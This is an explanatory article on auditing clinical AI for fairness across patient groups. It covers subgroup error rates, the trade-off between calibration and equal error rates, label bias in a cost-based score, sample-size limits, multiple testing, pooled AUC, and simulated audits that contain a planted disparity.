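# Auditing clinical AI for fairness: simulated tests of accuracy across patient groups and checks on filters for slurs and stereotypes

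## What a fairness audit of clinical AI examines

A fairness audit of a clinical AI system tests whether the system serves some groups of patients worse than others. The auditor sorts patients into subgroups by characteristics such as sex, age band, race, insurance or language, or by a combination of these, then runs the system on each subgroup and compares the results. If the system writes text, the auditor also looks for slurs, stereotypes and other wording that could harm or demean a patient.

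Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Of those hospitals, 74% had checked at least some of their models for bias and 57% had checked all or most of them, while 21% did not know. These figures are self-reported and come from a survey that about half of hospitals answered. Hospitals that report checking for bias may also have run very different checks.

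### The systems and the two harms

A risk score uses data from a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and past admissions, to estimate the chance that the patient will, for example, deteriorate on the ward or be readmitted within 30 days. Predicting risks for inpatients was the most common use that Chang and colleagues recorded. An image classifier indicates whether an X-ray, a retinal photograph or a picture of a skin lesion shows signs of disease.

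Language models, which produce text, came to hospitals later. They draft notes, summarize records, answer patients' messages and in some settings suggest how urgently a patient needs care. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in their records system and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Individual doctors have adopted AI faster. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80% of the 1,692 physicians surveyed used AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries.

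All of these systems can make more errors for some patient groups than for others. A score that misses more sick patients in one group delays their treatment. Nobody at the bedside will notice the disparity, because each case looks like an ordinary miss, so finding it requires counting the misses in each group.

An audit of a language model has to test for harmful text as well as unequal accuracy, because a model can pass one test and fail the other. A clinical note may call a patient by a slur, attribute an illness to a stereotype about the patient's ethnicity, or describe someone in pain as a drug seeker, even when every diagnosis in it is correct. A model that writes courteous notes may still rank one group's chest pain as less urgent.

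Hospitals and vendors try to stop harmful text with content filters, software that checks a language model's inputs and outputs and blocks or marks text it classifies as harmful. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which matches text against a list of forbidden words. Another kind, a guard model, is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Filters let some harmful text through and block some harmless text. Blocking harmless text is a problem in hospitals because doctors have to write about sex, violence, drugs and self-harm, and sometimes have to quote a patient's abusive words exactly.

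### Counting errors in two subgroups

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, half in subgroup A and half in subgroup B. A risk score assigns each patient either a 72% or a 2% chance of having a serious condition and flags those with the 72% chance.

| | Subgroup A | Subgroup B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the condition | 80 (16%) | 45 (9%) | 125 (12.5%) |
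| With the condition, flagged | 72 | 36 | 108 |
| With the condition, missed | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Without the condition, flagged | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| Without the condition, not flagged | 392 | 441 | 833 |
| Accuracy | 92.8% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 86.4% |
| False alarm rate | 6.7% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Accuracy is the share of patients the system classifies correctly, which is 94.1% here. It is a weak measure when the condition is rare, because a system that flagged nobody would still score 87.5%. It is even worse as a measure of fairness, since accuracy is higher in subgroup B even though the system misses a larger share of ill patients in that group.

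Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, 72 of 80 in A and 36 of 45 in B. The system misses 10% of A's cases and 20% of B's, so a patient with the condition is twice as likely to be missed in B. The false alarm rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the system flags, 28 of 420 in A and 14 of 455 in B. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, write that false alarms lead to unnecessary use of resources and to "alert fatigue", in which staff who have seen too many false alarms start to ignore real ones.

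AUC, or area under the curve, measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC does not depend on the threshold a hospital sets for flagging patients, it does not measure how many cases the hospital will miss at that threshold. In the table, the difference between 0.92 and 0.88 looks minor. The same problem occurs in real systems. In the systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, Alluhaibi (2026) reports sensitivity gaps of 6 to 28 percentage points between sexes, age groups and races on two public sets of chest X-rays, and notes that such gaps can occur even when the overall AUC is acceptable.

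Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome. The invented score is perfectly calibrated in both subgroups. Among patients given a predicted risk of 72%, 72 of 100 in A and 36 of 50 in B had the condition; among those given 2%, 8 of 400 in A and 9 of 450 in B did. Real scores are often not calibrated in every subgroup. Chakradeo and colleagues cite the Framingham Offspring score for type 2 diabetes, which overestimated risk in White Americans and underestimated it in Black Americans. Adjusting all patients' scores in the same way may not fix the problem. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026) describes models with nearly equal AUC across subgroups but unequal calibration. Applying one adjustment to every patient improved overall calibration but increased the differences between subgroups.

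### From rates to fairness criteria

A subgroup gap is the difference in any of these measures between two subgroups. Two summaries of it are common, and both come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). One is the equal opportunity difference, which is the difference in sensitivity between two groups. In the table it is 90% minus 80%, or 10 percentage points. It measures how far a system falls short of equal opportunity, the criterion that sensitivity be the same in every group. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) applies the measure to a calculator for urinary tract infection in children, on the ground that children who have an infection should have an equal chance of being identified as high-risk, regardless of race.

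Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires the same false alarm rate as well as the same sensitivity. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps. The sensitivity gap here is 10 points and the false alarm gap is 3.6, so the equalized odds difference is 10 points. If the system instead raised false alarms for 84 of A's 420 healthy patients (20%), the equalized odds difference would rise to about 17 points, while the equal opportunity difference would stay at 10. Papers shorten both terms to "EOD". *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it for the equal opportunity difference, so readers need to check a paper's definition before interpreting an "EOD of 0.10".

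Some audits also compare the share of each group that the system flags, which is 20% in A and 10% in B in the invented hospital. Equal shares are called demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity as a goal because even a perfect system would fail it whenever the outcome is more common in one group. In the invented hospital, a perfect system would flag 16% of A and 9% of B.

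### Why the criteria conflict

The invented score is perfectly calibrated, yet it misses B's cases twice as often as A's, and this is not a coincidence. If the hospital lowered B's threshold until B's error rates matched A's, the system would flag about 40 of B's 45 cases and about 30 of its 455 healthy patients. Only about 57% of flagged patients in B would then have the condition, compared with 72% in A, so a doctor who took a flag to mean a 72% chance of the condition would overestimate the risk for patients in B.

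Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into one equation. Write p for the prevalence of the condition in a group (the share of its members who have it) and v for the share of flagged patients who have it. Then, within each group:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × sensitivity

The equation follows from counting patients. There are (1 − v)/v false alarms for each correctly flagged patient, and multiplying by p/(1 − p) converts a share of the sick to a share of the healthy. The false alarm rate is therefore 0.190 × 0.389 × 0.9 = 6.7% for A and 0.099 × 0.389 × 0.8 = 3.1% for B. If v is the same in both groups but p differs, sensitivity and the false alarm rate cannot both be equal across the groups unless the system's flags are never wrong.

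Chouldechova examined COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had shown that it raised far more false alarms for Black defendants than for White ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending in either group. Both were right about the numbers, which was possible because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

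Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores with any number of levels, and named medical testing as one field it affects. They set three requirements: scores are calibrated in each group, sick patients have the same average score in both groups, and so do healthy patients. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of sick people in it. Let p be the share of the group that is sick, x the average score of the sick and y the average score of the healthy. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. Two groups with different p can have the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. The three requirements can therefore hold together only when prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups.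 Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to meeting all three requires coming close to one of those two situations, and that the result holds however the score is produced, including by human judgement.

The theorem forces a conflict between calibration and equal error rates only to the extent that prevalence differs between groups, and a more accurate score reduces that conflict. Many real systems are badly calibrated and also have unequal error rates, which the theorem does not require. But where prevalence does differ, a hospital has to decide which kind of equality matters most for the intended use. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026), in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations*, point out that the two kinds of error do unequal harm in medicine, because a missed case may delay diagnosis or treatment, while a false alarm brings anxiety, needless tests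 and wasted capacity. They conclude that an audit should report both error rates for each subgroup and avoid combining them into a single number. That seems right. Sensitivity deserves the most weight for a cheap follow-up test on a dangerous disease, and calibration probably does for a risk percentage that a doctor will read out to a patient.

### When the label is wrong

Every measure so far depends on the recorded outcome being true. In the best-known case of bias in clinical AI, the recorded outcome was the problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that threshold Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8,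 so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The score did not use race as an input. It predicted the next year's medical spending as a stand-in for need. At the same number of illnesses, Black patients generated about $1,800 less spending a year, probably partly because they had poorer access to care. The score was well calibrated for spending. In the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked the predictions against cost, the label the developer had chosen, would have passed the score.

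To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races near the threshold were equally ill. Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure assumes an idealized ranking. The effect was smaller when the team trained a score on chronic conditions. Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group, compared with 14.1% for a comparable score trained on cost. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers then kept the model and its inputs but replaced the label with one that combined health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

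### Why auditors turn to simulation

The obvious way to audit a system is to run it on a hospital's past patients. One obstacle is that subgroups are often small. Subgroup B in the invented hospital has 45 cases, so a single extra miss lowers the system's sensitivity for that group by more than two percentage points. Among B's patients over 80 who speak little English, there might be two cases or none.

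Privacy also limits audits. Hospitals cannot give patient records to anyone who wants to check a model, and some may lack data on the patient characteristic the audit needs. Chakradeo and colleagues contrast the United States, where hospitals routinely record race and ethnicity, with Denmark, where the law prohibits or tightly restricts collecting this information. Synthetic records can partly replace real ones. Obermeyer and colleagues could not release their patients' data, so they published a synthetic dataset instead. But Alberola and colleagues warn that synthetic data can reproduce, conceal or amplify bias if the underlying population was unbalanced.

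Real records also have the problem that the cost-based score exposed. The diagnoses and care they record may already reflect unequal treatment, so when an audit finds no gap, nobody can be sure whether the system is fair or the records conceal a disparity. A simulation avoids this problem because its designer can build in a known disparity. Alu and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients and gave men a lower chance of readmission than equally sick women, so they knew in advance what the audit should find.

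## What a measured gap between groups can and cannot mean

In the invented hospital above, measured sensitivity was 90% in subgroup A (80 cases) and 80% in subgroup B (45 cases). Another year's patients would have given somewhat different figures, so an auditor has to ask whether the 10-point gap is real before asking whether it is unfair. How reliably the auditor can tell depends mostly on the number of sick patients in the smaller group.

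### How many cases a gap needs

Take a bigger hospital with 800 cases in its main group and 40 in a minority group. The system flags 720 of the 800 and 32 of the 40, so the sensitivities are again 0.90 and 0.80. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true gaps that fit such data reasonably well. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two sensitivities and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of cases. The usual approximation is:

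gap ± 1.96 × √[s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂]

The main group contributes 0.09/800, or about 0.0001, to the sum under the root, and the minority group contributes 0.16/40, or 0.004. The interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.23, so the system may miss minority patients far more often than others, or slightly less often. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 40 minority-group cases, so adding thousands of patients from the main group would hardly narrow the interval.

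An auditor who can plan ahead can work out how many cases each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / gap²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist. The 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it does exist, which is called the power. For sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80, each group needs 7.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 200 cases. If 10% of patients have the condition, that takes about 2,000 patients per group. A gap half as large (0.90 against 0.85) needs about 680 cases, or 6,800 patients, per group. With 40 cases in one group and 800 in the other, the chance of detecting a real 10-point gap is only about one in three.

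The same reasoning run backwards gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap that a test of a given size can reliably tell from chance. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a pipeline for auditing clinical risk models, compute it as:

minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × √[2p(1 − p)/n]

Here p is an assumed rate and n is the number of cases in the smallest group. With p at 0.85 and n at 40, the formula gives 22 percentage points. The formula assumes both groups are that small. Counting the hospital's 800 other cases lowers the figure to about 16. Either way, an audit of this hospital could truthfully report "no significant difference" even if the system missed minority patients at twice the rate of other patients.

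False alarm rates are easier to estimate precisely than sensitivity, because healthy patients usually outnumber sick ones. In the first invented hospital, the 3.6-point gap in false alarm rates is based on 875 healthy patients and has an interval of 0.7 to 6.5 points. The 10-point gap in sensitivity has an interval of −3 to 23 points. A hospital that acted only on significant results would address A's extra false alarms but not B's missed cases.

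The first formula is unreliable when a group has only a few cases. If a system flags five cases out of five, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. Wilson's interval, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, gives a range of 57% to 100% for the same five patients.

Some groups are so small that no result could count as evidence of a real gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls this the "no-power" zone. Suppose a system turns down half of all patients for a program. It would turn down all four members of a group of four by chance one time in 16, which is too often to be significant at the 5% level. In a group of ten, the paper calculates, it would have to turn down at least nine for the result to be significant. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test confirmed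 a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating groups too small to test reliably as unresolved, then collecting more data, pooling groups, or looking at other evidence such as the features the system uses and documented practice.

The number of records can also overstate the number of patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) used 2,180 test X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients, but these came from only 552 people. A model tends to be right or wrong on several images of the same person together, so the researchers resampled whole patients when they estimated uncertainty. Language models add further noise because they may answer the same input differently on a second run.

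### Testing many groups at once

If two groups are equal, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a gap between them. Over 20 independent comparisons of such groups, the chance of at least one spurious gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 is tested at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of even one spurious gap at or below 5%, whether or not the groups overlap. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies it when comparing each subgroup with all the remaining patients. The stricter test needs more cases to detect a real gap. In the planning formula, 1.96 becomes 3.02, and the number of cases per group needed to tell 90% from 80% rises from about 200 to about 370.

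Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which allows some spurious findings but limits their expected share of all reported gaps to 5%. The auditor sorts the comparisons by p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the groups were equal. For 20 comparisons, the limit is 0.05 × 1/20 for the smallest p-value, 0.05 × 2/20 for the next, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that gap and every gap ranked before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and the rest exceed 0.05, the auditor reports three gaps with this procedure and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg is probably the better choice for an audit whose findings lead to further investigation, because an unnecessary investigation does less harm than an overlooked disparity.

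Many audits report the gap between the best and worst groups. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that this gap is above zero even when all groups perform equally, because chance affects each group's measured result. For example, if a system has a true sensitivity of 85% in four groups of 40 cases each, the best group's measured sensitivity will be about 12 percentage points higher than the worst group's on average.

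Combining characteristics makes both problems worse. Two sexes, four age bands, five race categories and three kinds of insurance make 120 combinations. A test set of 2,000 patients with 200 cases would average fewer than two cases per combination. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which looked for patients on whom clinical models disagree, had this problem. Its strongest adequately powered signal came from a broad group of patients with cardiac diagnoses, and its estimates for narrower cardiac groups were less certain. Few audits seem to address the problem. *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2025), a review of 41 studies, collected 62 fairness measures. *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a news summary of the review as later published, lists uncertainty and intersectionality among the matters that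 receive less attention.

### Which groups studies compare

Auditors mostly test legally protected groups that are already recorded in the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI published from 2020 to 2024.

| Characteristic used to define groups | Studies (of 73) |
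|---|---|
| Any demographic characteristic | 66 (90%) |
| Sex | 49 (67%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 47 (64%) |
| Age | 26 (36%) |
| Any socioeconomic characteristic | 14 (19%) |
| Insurance | 6 (8%) |
| Any clinical characteristic, such as other illnesses | 10 (14%) |
| Any feature of the institution, such as scanner type | 4 (5%) |

The listed characteristics do not include language or disability. The search covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so the counts cover only part of the field.

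Even a familiar category such as race can be defined in different ways. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a study that found 14 different racial classification schemes in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness, and another in which small changes in definition doubled the measured disparity. Merging several small groups into "non-White" produces enough cases for a test, but the test may then show no gap even if the system does well for one of those groups and badly for another.

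The same team also asked people at Stanford Health Care who might be harmed by three AI tools, one that discouraged unnecessary laboratory tests, one that looked for a rare heart condition and one that predicted readmission. Interviews and focus groups with patients, clinicians and developers identified 11 at-risk groups, most of them defined by socioeconomic or clinical factors. Asking people is an inexpensive way to choose groups before looking at any results. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) instead search the data for groups in which a risk model performs differently, with a focus on calibration. Such a search makes many comparisons, so an auditor would want to confirm any groups it finds in new patients.

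### Measures that do not add up across groups

The first hospital's overall sensitivity of 86.4% is the average of A's 90% and B's 80%, weighted by each group's share of the cases, so it has to lie between the two. The overall false alarm rate is likewise an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the healthy patients.

Epidemiologists call a measure collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values for the parts. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) gives an example in which the risk difference is −0.078 in one half of a population and −0.369 in the other. These average to −0.224, which is the risk difference for the whole population. The odds ratio for the same population does not average this way. An audit that reports gaps as odds ratios can therefore find an overall gap that differs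 from any weighted average of the subgroup gaps, even when the arithmetic is correct.

The pooled AUC need not be an average of the groups' AUCs, for another reason. Pooling creates pairs of a case and a non-case that neither group contains. Suppose every case in group A scores 0.9 and every non-case 0.6, while in group B cases score 0.5 and non-cases 0.2. Within each group, every case outranks every non-case, so each group's AUC is 1.0. Across groups, A's cases (0.9) outrank B's non-cases (0.2), but B's cases (0.5) rank below A's non-cases (0.6). If the groups are equal in size and prevalence, each of the four kinds of pair makes up a quarter of the total. Three kinds are in the right order, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

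*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the general rule. The pooled AUC is a weighted sum over every pairing of groups g and h:

pooled AUC = sum of (share of cases in g) × (share of non-cases in h) × AUC(g, h)

AUC(g, h) is the chance that a case from group g ranks above a non-case from group h. Subgroup reports usually give only the within-group values, where g and h are the same. The omitted cross-group values can raise the pooled AUC. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group have a condition, a score based only on group membership has an AUC of 0.5 within each group and 0.8 overall.

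The cross-group terms matter because hospitals normally apply one threshold to all patients. In the example with the two perfect AUCs, a threshold of 0.55 would flag everyone in group A, sick or healthy, and nobody in group B. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 models that detect findings on chest X-rays in each of two hospitals that record race. No model's AUC differed significantly by race in either hospital. At the shared threshold, however, 107 models had a statistically significant race difference in false alarm rate in one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the other hospital, 54 models had a significant difference, with a median of 6 extra false alarms per 100.

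One remedy is to report ranking across groups as well as within them. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "group-level" AUC that counts every pair of patients with at least one member in the group. The paper applies it to PREVENT, an equation that predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years, using the records of 166,088 US patients. The ordinary AUC was 0.781 for Hispanic or Latino patients and 0.777 for others, while the group-level AUC was 0.710 and 0.785 respectively.

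The paper's second analysis complicates this apparent disparity, which the ordinary figures had hidden. When Wang and colleagues accounted for when each patient fell ill, using the concordance index (a version of AUC for the timing of events), the group-level figure was higher for Hispanic or Latino patients, at 0.841 against 0.775. The order also reversed for Asian patients compared with Black and White patients. Most pairs involving a small group are cross-group pairs, so the group-level figure depends heavily on how high the group's scores are compared with everyone else's, even where the difference in risk is real. The figure also can't be used to tell which group is worse off. In the example with perfect AUCs, both groups get a group-level AUC of 0.67, although only B's patients go unflagged. A hospital would learn more from the separate cross-group terms, and still more from the error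 rates at the threshold it uses.

Choosing between two models on subgroup AUCs is also risky because these leave out the cross-group terms. A model can have the higher AUC in every subgroup and still rank patients in the combined population worse. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) proves that checking whether one score is at least as good as another for every possible mix of groups is coNP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in all cases as the number of groups grows. The paper adds that this does not make subgroup reporting useless.

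### When a perfect model performs unequally

A gap can be real and properly measured without coming from a fault in the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, considered the best possible model, one that returns the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. They found that even this model was not guaranteed to perform equally well in every group in any of the situations they studied.

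Their reasoning starts from what produces the data. Sometimes the inputs help to cause the outcome, as smoking does heart disease. Sometimes the outcome causes the inputs, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. In each case the groups can differ in two basic ways. For a model that does not use group membership as an input, the consequences are these:

| How the groups differ | What stays the same | What accounts for the gap |
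|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: their inputs differ | The risk that goes with any given inputs | The inputs |
| Outcome shift: the same inputs carry different risks | The mix of inputs | Neither the inputs nor the outcome alone |
| Label shift: the condition is more common in one group | How the condition shows itself | The outcome |
| Presentation shift: the condition shows itself differently | How common the condition is | Neither the inputs nor the outcome alone |

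The first invented hospital is an example of covariate shift. A high score meant a 72% risk and a low score a 2% risk in both subgroups. But only 10% of B had a high score, compared with 20% of A, so a larger share of B's cases occurred among low-risk patients, and the score missed those cases.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a check for this, called controlled evaluation. The auditor chooses a variable that might explain the gap, weights the whole population so that this variable is distributed as it is in the subgroup, and compares the weighted performance with the subgroup's. In the invented hospital, the auditor would weight all 1,000 patients so that 10% had the high score. The weighted sensitivity would be 0.1 × 0.72 / (0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.02), or 80%. This equals B's figure, so the difference in scores accounts for the whole gap. The model still misses B's patients twice as often, but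 the hospital learns that retraining it on the same inputs would not help and that better information is needed about patients who look low-risk.

Equal error rates can also be misleading. Under label shift, any model that ignores group membership has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate in every group, so an audit of error rates would find no gap even if the model missed half the sick patients in each one. Chouldechova's equation implies that a flagged patient would still be more likely not to have the condition in the group where it is rarer.

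All of this assumes that the data represent the patients the hospital will treat. Selection can break that assumption in a way that no check on the data will detect. In one of the simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, the dataset included 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. For people whose true risk was 50%, the recorded risk would be 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model trained on those records would underestimate risk in both groups, more severely in the second, but would look well calibrated when tested on the same records. Measurement errors can have the same effect, as they did with the score trained on medical spending. For instance, if doctors test one group less often, more of its cases go undiagnosed and are recorded as healthy patients.

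The team tested its reasoning on simulated data, usually with 50,000 records for training and 20,000 for testing. The results generally matched the theory. Weighting by the inputs removed the gaps only under covariate shift, or when the groups' inputs barely overlapped. In the other situations, including each person's group as an input improved the model's predictions, though often either sensitivity or the false alarm rate improved while the other got worse.

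With real data, the auditor does not know the causal diagram. Pfohl and colleagues also used Californian census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained much more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. For insurance, knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same inputs predicted coverage differently in different groups.

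The paper recommends using these weighted comparisons alongside ordinary subgroup results, and choosing the variable based on what is known about how the data arose. It acknowledges that the comparisons have a serious weakness, because they work best for models that already fit well. Under covariate shift, a terrible model that ignores group membership passes the input-weighted check just as a perfect one does, so a gap can seem to come from population differences when it exists because the developer had too few patients from one group. An auditor should therefore also try to build a better model for the group that does worse. If more data or a separate model closes the gap, population differences did not cause it.

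Closing the gap is also a poor goal in itself, because a developer can do it by making the model worse for the group it works well for. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* reports that this often happens. It proposes measuring subgroup net benefit, which counts the cases a model catches in each group and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. The penalty depends on how harmful an unnecessary test or treatment would be, which clinicians have to decide before the audit begins.

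## Simulated patients with a known, planted disparity

The designer of a simulation knows which disparity it contains, so simulated patients can be used to test whether an audit finds it. The results apply only to the audit, and a hospital cannot use them to draw conclusions about its own patients or any system it has bought.

### Building a simulated audit

The readmission study by Alu and colleagues is small enough to follow from start to finish. It has six steps:

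1. Choose the features. Each of the 1,000 invented patients has an age, a body mass index (BMI), a gender and a 35% chance of having another illness.
2. Write an equation that turns these features into a risk of readmission within 30 days.
3. Add a term that gives one group a different risk. This is the planted disparity.
4. Draw each patient's outcome at random, using that patient's risk.
5. Train a model on 700 of the patients.
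6. Audit the model on the other 300 and compare the findings with the planted term.

The equation, with the planted term at the end, is:

log-odds of readmission = −1.0 + 0.5 × age + 0.4 × BMI + 1.0 × other illness − 0.3 × male

Age and BMI here are rescaled differences from the average, and the risk is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). A woman of average age and BMI who has another illness has log-odds of 0, or a 50% risk. A man with the same features has log-odds of −0.3, or a 43% risk.

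Alu and colleagues trained two models on these patients. One was a logistic regression, which fits an equation of the same form as the one above. The other was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. The logistic regression flagged 70.6% of the women who were readmitted and 45.0% of the men, figures that correspond to 36 of 51 women and 27 of 60 men. Its equal opportunity difference was therefore 0.256. To compare this with chance, the team shuffled the gender labels 1,000 times while leaving the predictions and outcomes alone. Only about 7 of the shuffles produced a gap that large, for a p-value of 0.008. The forest's gap was 0.055, with a p-value of 0.57. (The paper also gives the forest's gap as 0.075.)

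The paper concludes that the forest was the less biased model, though harder to inspect. The evidence for this is weak. When the team split the data into fifths and tested on each in turn, the average gaps were 0.226 for the logistic regression (95% interval 0.03 to 0.42) and 0.133 for the forest (−0.04 to 0.31). Only the regression's gap was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two models differ, and the team did not test the difference. The forest was also less accurate (67.7% against 75.3%), and when the team tuned it to reach 70.7%, its gap doubled to 0.111.

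### Whether the planted difference is a bias

The planted term changes men's true readmission rate. A model that returned every patient's true risk and flagged anyone at 50% or above would flag the woman in the example but not the man, and it would be right about both risks. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that such a model would have a sensitivity gap of about 10 percentage points. Pfohl and colleagues described this as outcome shift, in which the same inputs carry different risks in different groups. The shuffling test can show that a gap is larger than chance would produce, but not that the model is treating anyone wrongly.

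The logistic regression did make a real mistake, though a different one from the one planted. In the test set, 36% of men and 39% of women were readmitted, yet the model flagged 22% of men and 39% of women. It had learned a gender coefficient of −0.733 from data built with −0.30. The same overshoot appears in every simulation that the team ran:

| Planted coefficient | Learned coefficient | Equal opportunity difference |
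|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.438 | 0.158 |
| −0.20 | −0.595 | 0.352 |
| −0.30 | −0.733 | 0.256 |
| −0.50 | −0.778 | 0.200 |
| −0.80 | −1.223 | 0.298 |

The learned coefficient is too large by 0.28 to 0.43 in each of the five datasets. A straight line through the five points puts it at about −0.36 when the planted coefficient is zero, so the same procedure might well have reported a disparity in data that had none. The code fixes the random seed, the number that determines all of a program's random draws, which may explain the error. If all five datasets share a seed, they may also share the same chance imbalance between men and women.

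Alu and colleagues report no run with a planted coefficient of zero, which would have shown how large a gap appears without a planted disparity. They count all five simulations as successful detections but give a p-value only for the one at −0.30. With about 110 readmitted patients in a test set, a gap of 0.158 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.18, so the weakest planted effect would probably not have been significant on their own test. They attribute the uneven gaps in the last column to an interaction between the threshold and large effects, but chance could easily produce the same pattern.

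The paper's experiment with removing gender has a similar problem. Removing gender from the logistic regression's inputs reduced the difference between the shares of men and women it flagged from 0.174 to 0.089. The paper attributes the remaining difference to proxies, features that reveal a patient's gender indirectly. But the simulation, as the paper describes it, assigns age, BMI and illness without regard to gender, so there should be no proxies. With 132 women and 168 men, a difference of 0.089 could be due to chance.

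Simulating many datasets per setting would fix most of this. The planning checklist in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* calls for enough simulations to make Monte Carlo error, the chance variation in the simulation's own results, acceptably small. For an audit that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, estimating that rate to within 1.4 percentage points takes about 1,000 runs with no planted disparity. Simulated patients cost almost nothing, so there is little reason to use only one dataset per setting.

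### Planting the disparity in the records

To simulate bias in the usual sense, a designer needs a true version of each patient and a separate recorded version. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026), which uses loans as its example, writes this as three equations:

Y = f(X) + ε

recorded X = g(X)

recorded Y = h(Y)

X stands for a person's true features, Y for the true outcome and ε for random noise. The functions g and h distort what reaches the records. This separation lets an auditor score a model against both the truth and the records.

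The same equation can represent two different disparities. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reprints Bias on Demand, an earlier framework for generating data with chosen biases. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) builds on that framework and points out that two of its settings are mathematically equivalent. One represents past injustice that lowered a group's outcomes, and the other represents inaccurate records of those outcomes. Likewise, the −0.3 coefficient for men in the readmission equation could mean that men return to hospital less often, or that hospitals fail to record some of the men who do. The simulated data look the same in both cases, but a model that learns the coefficient is accurate in the first and biased in the second.

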